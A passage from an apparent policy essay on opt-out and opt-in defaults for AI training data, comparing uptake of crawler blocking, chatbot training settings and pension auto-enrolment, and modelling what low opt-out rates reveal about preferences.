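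Even so, publishers who refuse may lose readers. Zhao and Berman compared large news publishers that block generative AI crawlers with others that don't. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* reports that the blockers had lower traffic. PPC Land puts the loss at about 7 percent of weekly traffic after blocking.

It isn't clear why refusing would do that much harm. Some publishers may have blocked search crawlers and page fetchers along with training crawlers, and so disappeared from chatbots' answers. Publishers may also have started blocking when they were already losing readers, since a newspaper in trouble has more reason to try something new. This is hard to rule out when the publishers being compared chose for themselves whether to block. The result is also weak evidence about small sites, which may depend more on being discovered and less on readers who already know their name.

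Uncertainty about lost traffic is a reason not to refuse. A site owner who can't tell whether blocking GPTBot will reduce visits by 7 percent or not at all may sensibly allow the crawler.

### What an opt-in default would change

An opt-in default would remove most of the difficulty with copies. If silence meant no, the photographer wouldn't need the travel blog, the social platform or the forum to refuse on her behalf, because a developer would need permission for the picture wherever it found it. Some copies would still be used without her permission. The person who posted the screenshot might agree to training on it without any right to do so, and the developer might not be able to tell.

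An opt-in default would also solve part of the timing problem, since work would stay out of training data until its owner agreed. But a person who agreed and then changed their mind would face the same problem as someone who opts out late today. The new default also wouldn't remove anything from models companies have already trained.

An opt-in rule would not end disobedience, because a crawler that ignores a refusal can just as easily ignore the absence of permission. Disobedience might be easier to prove, though, because the developer would have to produce the permission, whereas Kneschke had to show what software could read in 2021.

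Changing the default would do least to protect site owners from losing their place in search results when they refuse. A search engine could require permission to train as a condition of appearing in its results, and most site owners would agree because they need to be found, which is also why they don't refuse Googlebot now. They need a rule that separates search from AI use, whether the law treats silence as consent or refusal.

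## What the uptake figures show when set side by side

About 70 percent of German mini-job workers left the pension scheme in which they were enrolled by default. About 10 percent of AudioSparx's musicians withheld their work from Stability AI, and 0.19 percent of live Squarespace sites use the platform's opt-out setting for AI crawlers. Some defaults permit a use and others prevent it, so the table gives the share of people who left the default in either case. The figures for IdoSell and for Squarespace as a whole come from Lawenda, and those for Germany come from Bucher-Koenen and colleagues.

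Meta has never said how many Europeans objected to its AI training. The best evidence of what its users wanted is *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), a survey commissioned by noyb, one of Meta's opponents.

| Case | Default, and who set it | What leaving it costs | Who gains when people do nothing | Share who left the default | Best evidence of what people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
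| Pension at an American insurer | Saving 3% of pay; the employer | The employer's match, after a year's service | Mostly the employee | 14% of people hired in 1998–99 | 37% saved when they had to sign up themselves |
| German mini-jobs | Enrolment; the government | A one-page form | The pension scheme, and workers close to qualifying for a pension | About 70% of new jobs, 2013–2016 | 63% of workers observed under both defaults never enrolled |
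| Cookie notice with empty boxes, German shop | No tracking; EU law | Several clicks | Visitors who dislike tracking | Under 0.1% of all visitors, 2019 | More visitors accepted than declined when the two buttons looked alike |
| EU copyright law | Mining allowed; EU legislators | Learning the rule and getting a signal onto every site | AI developers | No figure | No figure for rightholders in general |
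| robots.txt, million most visited sites | Crawling allowed; the format's designers | Writing a file and keeping it current | AI companies | 10.6% refused GPTBot, August–September 2025 | No figure |
| Artists on Squarespace | Crawling allowed; Squarespace | One click, once they find the switch | AI companies | 17% of 293 artists, 2024 | 97% of 203 artists surveyed would like a blocking tool |
| All live Squarespace sites | Same | Same | Same | 0.19% in five countries, October 2026 | No figure |
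| IdoSell shops | Crawling refused; IdoSell | One switch | Shops that object to AI crawlers | At most about 5% of 2,558 shops, October 2026 | No figure |
| Meta's European users | Training; Meta | An objection form | Meta | No figure | 7% of 1,000 German users wanted it, 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Training; OpenAI | Finding a switch in the settings | OpenAI | Unknown; probably at most 14% of regular British users, mid-2024 | Four of ten students opted out once a panel showed them the switch |
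| AudioSparx | Training; AudioSparx | A share of the revenue | AudioSparx and Stability AI | About 10% of artists, 2023 | 95% of songwriters polled in Australia and New Zealand wanted AI companies to ask first |

The last two columns of the pension and cookie rows compare the same kind of people under different designs. The rows about AI training mostly compare one group's behaviour with another group's opinions, as with AudioSparx's musicians and the Australian songwriters.

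### From preference to uptake

A simple model helps explain how the opt-out rate can be low. The rate equals the share of people who would prefer to opt out, multiplied by the share of those people who know they can, multiplied by the share of that informed group who find it worth the effort.

A hypothetical chatbot called Wren has 1,000 users, and its owner trains on their conversations unless they turn this off. Suppose 700 of them don't want their conversations used for training. Of these, 40 percent (280 people) know about the setting, and half of those (140) turn training off.

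70% × 40% × 50% = 14%

Another chatbot, Heron, has the same default and also has 1,000 users. Only 140 object, but all of them know about the setting and use it, so uptake is also 14 percent. Wren's owner trains on the conversations of 560 people who would rather it didn't, while Heron's owner trains on no one's against their wishes.

The 14 percent figure alone is consistent with any share of objectors from 14 to 100 percent. Information about awareness narrows this range. If 40 percent of objectors know about the setting, at least 35 percent of users must object, because 14 is 40 percent of 35. A survey would have to measure awareness among objectors specifically, because they may follow news about AI training more closely than other users.

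The shares also influence one another. People who care a lot are more likely to look for a setting and to put up with a bad form. The last share depends on whether people believe refusing will work, as well as on how many clicks it takes. Lawenda cites research finding that people's efforts to protect themselves online depended less on their skills than on attitudes such as cynicism about privacy. An artist who expects crawlers to ignore robots.txt may know how to write the file and still not bother.

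When few people know about an option, making it easier to use achieves little. In the 2024 British survey, 14.1 percent of regular chatbot users knew they could opt out. If 70 percent of such users objected, objectors were no better informed than the rest, and half of the informed objectors opted out, uptake would be about 5 percent. A settings page so easy to use that every informed objector opted out could raise that to about 10 percent. Telling everyone about the existing page could raise it to 35 percent, if the newly informed were as willing to act.

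Meta's second attempt in Europe addressed both awareness and effort by giving users more notice and an easier form, which the Data Protection Commission says was available for over a year. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) describes the form as easy to find, read and use. The form may be easy for someone who has the link, but most of the German users in noyb's survey didn't remember the notice containing it.

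### What a second default reveals

Wren and Heron would have very different uptake if both switched to opt-in. Wren has 300 users who don't mind their data being used for training. If 40 percent of them know they can opt in, and half of those do, 60 people (6 percent of its users) would opt in. Heron has 860 willing users, and if they are as well informed and diligent as its objectors, all 860 would opt in.

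If people leave a default only for something they prefer, the share who opt out is the minimum share who object to training, and the share who opt in is the minimum share who are willing. At least 14 percent of Wren's users object and at least 6 percent are willing. The other 80 percent kept whichever default they were given, so the true share of objectors could be anywhere from 14 to 94 percent. At Heron the two minimums add up to 100 percent, so nobody's preference is unknown.

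Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, derive these limits formally and illustrate them with an example about data. Suppose 40 percent of an internet company's customers let it use their data under an opt-in rule and 65 percent under an opt-out rule. Out of every 100 customers, 40 would agree under either rule, 35 would refuse under either rule, and 25 would follow the default. The share who really prefer to agree is between 40 and 65 percent.

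This reasoning rests on four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change what people want.
- The people who face each default are alike, as if chance had assigned them.
- Anyone who would choose the same thing under both defaults really wants it.
- Nobody chooses something only because it isn't the default.

All four can fail. The third fails for a visitor who accepts cookies under any design because they think declining will lock them out of the site. The fourth may have failed in the Netherlands, where many registered organ donors changed their status to non-donor when the register became opt-out. Without the fourth, the lower limit in the data example falls to 5 percent (40 minus 35) and the upper limit rises to 100 percent, so most customers could prefer one option even though most choose the other under both rules.

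The German pension reform allows a rough check of the method. About 6 percent of mini-job workers enrolled under the opt-in rule and 29 percent under the opt-out rule. If the method is right, between 6 and 29 percent wanted to enrol and at least 71 percent wanted to stay out. In Bucher-Koenen and colleagues' records of individual workers under both rules, 63 percent never enrolled, 2 percent always did and 17 percent followed the default. The method's estimates are broadly right, but the remaining 18 percent of workers fit none of its groups. Some of them may have had good reason to decide differently from one job to the next, for instance because they were getting close to qualifying for a pension.

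### The shop platforms again

IdoSell refuses AI crawlers by default, and 4.8 percent of its shops lack the refusal. Squarespace admits them by default, and 0.19 percent of its sites refuse them. These figures don't show how many site owners want to refuse AI crawlers, even if the two platforms' customers are assumed to be alike. On that assumption, at least 0.19 percent want to refuse them, up to 4.8 percent have shown that they want to admit them, and about 95 percent follow the default. The share who want to refuse could therefore be almost anything between 0.19 and 95.2 percent.

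Even that range may be too narrow, because the customers differ and Lawenda's counts probably miss some of the people who left each default.

Shoptet's figures also don't show how many of its customers want the refusal. About 1 percent of its shops permit every use, and roughly a third or more have no line about AI. The figures don't distinguish between owners who cleared the setting and shops where Shoptet never added the line. If the owners cleared it, between 33 and 40 percent of Shoptet's customers turned the refusal down, and at most 60 to 67 percent want it. If Shoptet never added the line, only about 1 percent are known to have turned it down, and up to 99 percent could want it.

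Platforms could make much better comparisons with their own records. Lawenda suggests studying changes of default as natural experiments, and Shoptet's summer 2026 release was such a change. A platform that logged every customer's setting before and after a change could compare the same people under both defaults and distinguish a cleared setting from one that never existed. It could also randomly assign new customers one default or the other.

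### Why the shares differ so much

Effort can't explain most of the differences in the table. German workers had to fill in and sign a form, which takes longer than clicking a switch on Squarespace, yet about 70 percent of them did it.

The workers had more to gain, since opting out saved them up to €17.50 a month, and they were more likely to know about the choice. Most opted out in the first month of the job, so they must have learned about the form around the time they started. The default's effect also shrank by about one percentage point for every ten months a worker had previously spent in mini-jobs, which suggests that people learn how a system works by encountering it repeatedly. Squarespace customers probably have fewer chances to learn this way, since they may set up only one website in ten years.

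Effort matters more once people have the choice in front of them. Everyone in the cookie experiment saw the banner, so moving the "reject all" button to another screen could raise consent by more than 20 percentage points. Effort probably matters for artists too, since they used a simple switch more often than they edited a file.

The interests of whoever designs a choice affect uptake mostly by changing how many people know about the choice and how much effort it takes. A company that gains from inaction has little reason to advertise the alternative or make it easier to choose. American banks lost money when customers did nothing under the opt-in overdraft rule, so they marketed the service hard, and many customers agreed to it. IdoSell has no obvious reason to press its merchants to admit AI crawlers, and at least 95 percent of its shops still have the default. If the banks had given customers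 only a settings page, the protective default would probably have lasted much longer.

AudioSparx only partly fits this pattern. It gained when artists stayed in, and it offered them money, yet about one in ten opted out. The deal concerned their own music and a product that might compete with it, so they probably had more at stake than the average website owner.

### How far the pension comparison holds

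The German reform shows that whether most people stay in a default pension depends on the pension, though both defenders and critics of opt-out schemes often cite pensions as proof that most people keep the default. American states such as Oregon and California run automatic savings plans without an employer match, and Bucher-Koenen and colleagues note that many people opt out of those too. American company pensions keep members partly because leaving means giving up the employer's money.

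The German workers' tendency to leave a default that didn't suit them is weak support for opt-out schemes in AI, because those workers knew more about their choice than chatbot users do. Three-quarters of those in the linked survey always knew whether they were enrolled, while three-quarters of regular chatbot users in Britain didn't know whether they could opt out. The fact that few people leave AI training therefore may not mean that it suits them. Even in Germany, the default had about twice the effect on workers who were wrong about their own enrolment, and chatbot users resemble that group more than they resemble the typical mini-job worker.

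The usual justification for pension defaults doesn't apply well to AI training either. As *Design and Creation of an Opt-out System* explains, most experts think that saving for retirement is good for the vast majority of workers, so joining by accident is a smaller mistake than missing out by accident. With AI training, accidental inclusion is harder to undo than accidental exclusion. The other justification is that automatic enrolment corrects people's tendency to give too much weight to the present and put off saving. An opt-out default for AI training exploits that tendency, because people also put off looking for a privacy setting.

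### What each remedy would change

The table compares remedies for Wren's users, of whom 70 in every 100 object and 30 don't mind. It shows the best case for each remedy. It assumes that every objector who knows about a shared signal finds it convenient enough to use, that a prompted choice is neutral and everyone answers it honestly, and that opt-in leaves awareness and effort unchanged.

| Design | Users whose conversations go into training | Objectors among them | Willing users left out |
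|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, as now | 86 | 56 | 0 |
| Opt-out with published rates | 86 | 56 | 0 |
| Opt-out with one signal for all services | 72 | 42 | 0 |
| Prompted choice | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Opt-in | 6 | 0 | 24 |

A prompted choice has the largest effect, because it makes users aware of the setting and saves them the effort of finding it. It takes each user a few seconds, or longer if every service asks separately. People without a settled view still have to answer, and some will click whatever closes the screen. Wren's owner would lose almost two-thirds of the conversations it now trains on, which gives it a strong reason to word the question in its own favour.

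Nezhad and colleagues came closest to a direct test, in a small study of ten students. None looked for ChatGPT's training switch when they used the plain version, but four opted out in a later session that showed them the switch. All ten used the plain version first, so practice may have contributed a little to the change. A company could easily run a proper test with a hundred thousand users.

In separate work on American pensions, the economists Goldin and Reck examine when it's best to make people choose. They estimate that employees act as if leaving the default cost them about $2,000. Part of this is real trouble, and part may be procrastination or another mistake. If the real trouble is worth less than about $120 to $180, the best policy is to make employees choose. Otherwise, the best policy is the default that the fewest people leave. Answering a question about AI training is far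 less trouble than choosing a savings rate, but many users also have far less at stake, so the dollar figures don't transfer.

**One signal for all services** would let people refuse once, with very little effort. Developers would have to agree on a format, recognise the signal everywhere and attach it to the right data. They would also lose some data from people who would have made exceptions, such as a user who distrusts most companies but is happy to help one. The signal's main weakness is that it doesn't help people who have never heard of it, so 42 of Wren's objectors stay in. A browser that asked everyone once, during installation, would remove most of this weakness. This prompted choice would apply everywhere and interrupt people far less than separate questions from each service.

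Opt-in protects every objector, including those who never hear of the choice, but it leaves out 24 of Wren's 30 willing users and deprives the developer of nearly all its data. The 6 percent is probably too low for a real service, because an opt-in rule gives the developer a reason to tell people about the setting, while an opt-out rule gives it a reason to keep quiet. Users would learn more about their choice under opt-in, though they might also be pestered, as bank customers were.

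Which default is better depends on the people who accept whichever one they are given. In *Which Way to Nudge*, Goldin (2015) imagines a sandwich shop that gives each customer a free apple or orange. When the apples are nearer the till, 80 percent of customers take an apple, but when the oranges are nearer, only 40 percent do. So 40 percent always take an apple, 20 percent always take an orange, and 40 percent take whichever is nearer. Customers with firm tastes get their fruit either way, so the fact that more of them prefer apples is no reason to put apples in front. The choice should depend on what the other 40 percent like, which can't be learned from the sales records. For the same reason, a low opt-out rate doesn't show that opt-out is the right default.

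Goldin adds that firm choosers also matter if going against the default takes real effort, and that they matter most when everyone else has little at stake. This may be why an opt-out rule can make sense for cookies, where it saves many people a click.

If only 14 percent of Wren's users objected, and awareness and effort stayed the same, an opt-out rule would include about 11 objectors in every 100 users, and an opt-in rule would leave out about 69 willing people. Opt-in would then be the better rule only if a mistaken inclusion were at least about six times as bad as a mistaken exclusion. That could well be true for an illustrator whose style a model learns to imitate, but it probably isn't for someone who asks a chatbot for pasta recipes.

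Some economists think opt-out can also be better for society. Bouckaert and Degryse (2013), in *Default Options and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that collect information about customers who keep whatever default they are given. In their model, opt-out makes competition tougher, fewer companies enter the market, and society does better overall. But the model covers companies that use customer information to compete on price. It doesn't cover AI training, where the data can help build a product that competes with the people who supplied it.

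Publishing opt-out rates would not by itself change anyone's setting. It would cost users nothing and developers very little, since a company that honours refusals already has to track them. The greater concern for a company would be embarrassment, or pressure from regulators if the rate jumped after a redesign. But a company could also present a low rate as proof that its users are content. To prevent this, it could ask a random 1 percent of its users directly, with no answer preselected, and publish their answers beside the opt-out rate. Wren's owner would then have to report that 70 percent of users refuse when asked and 14 percent refuse when left to find the setting.
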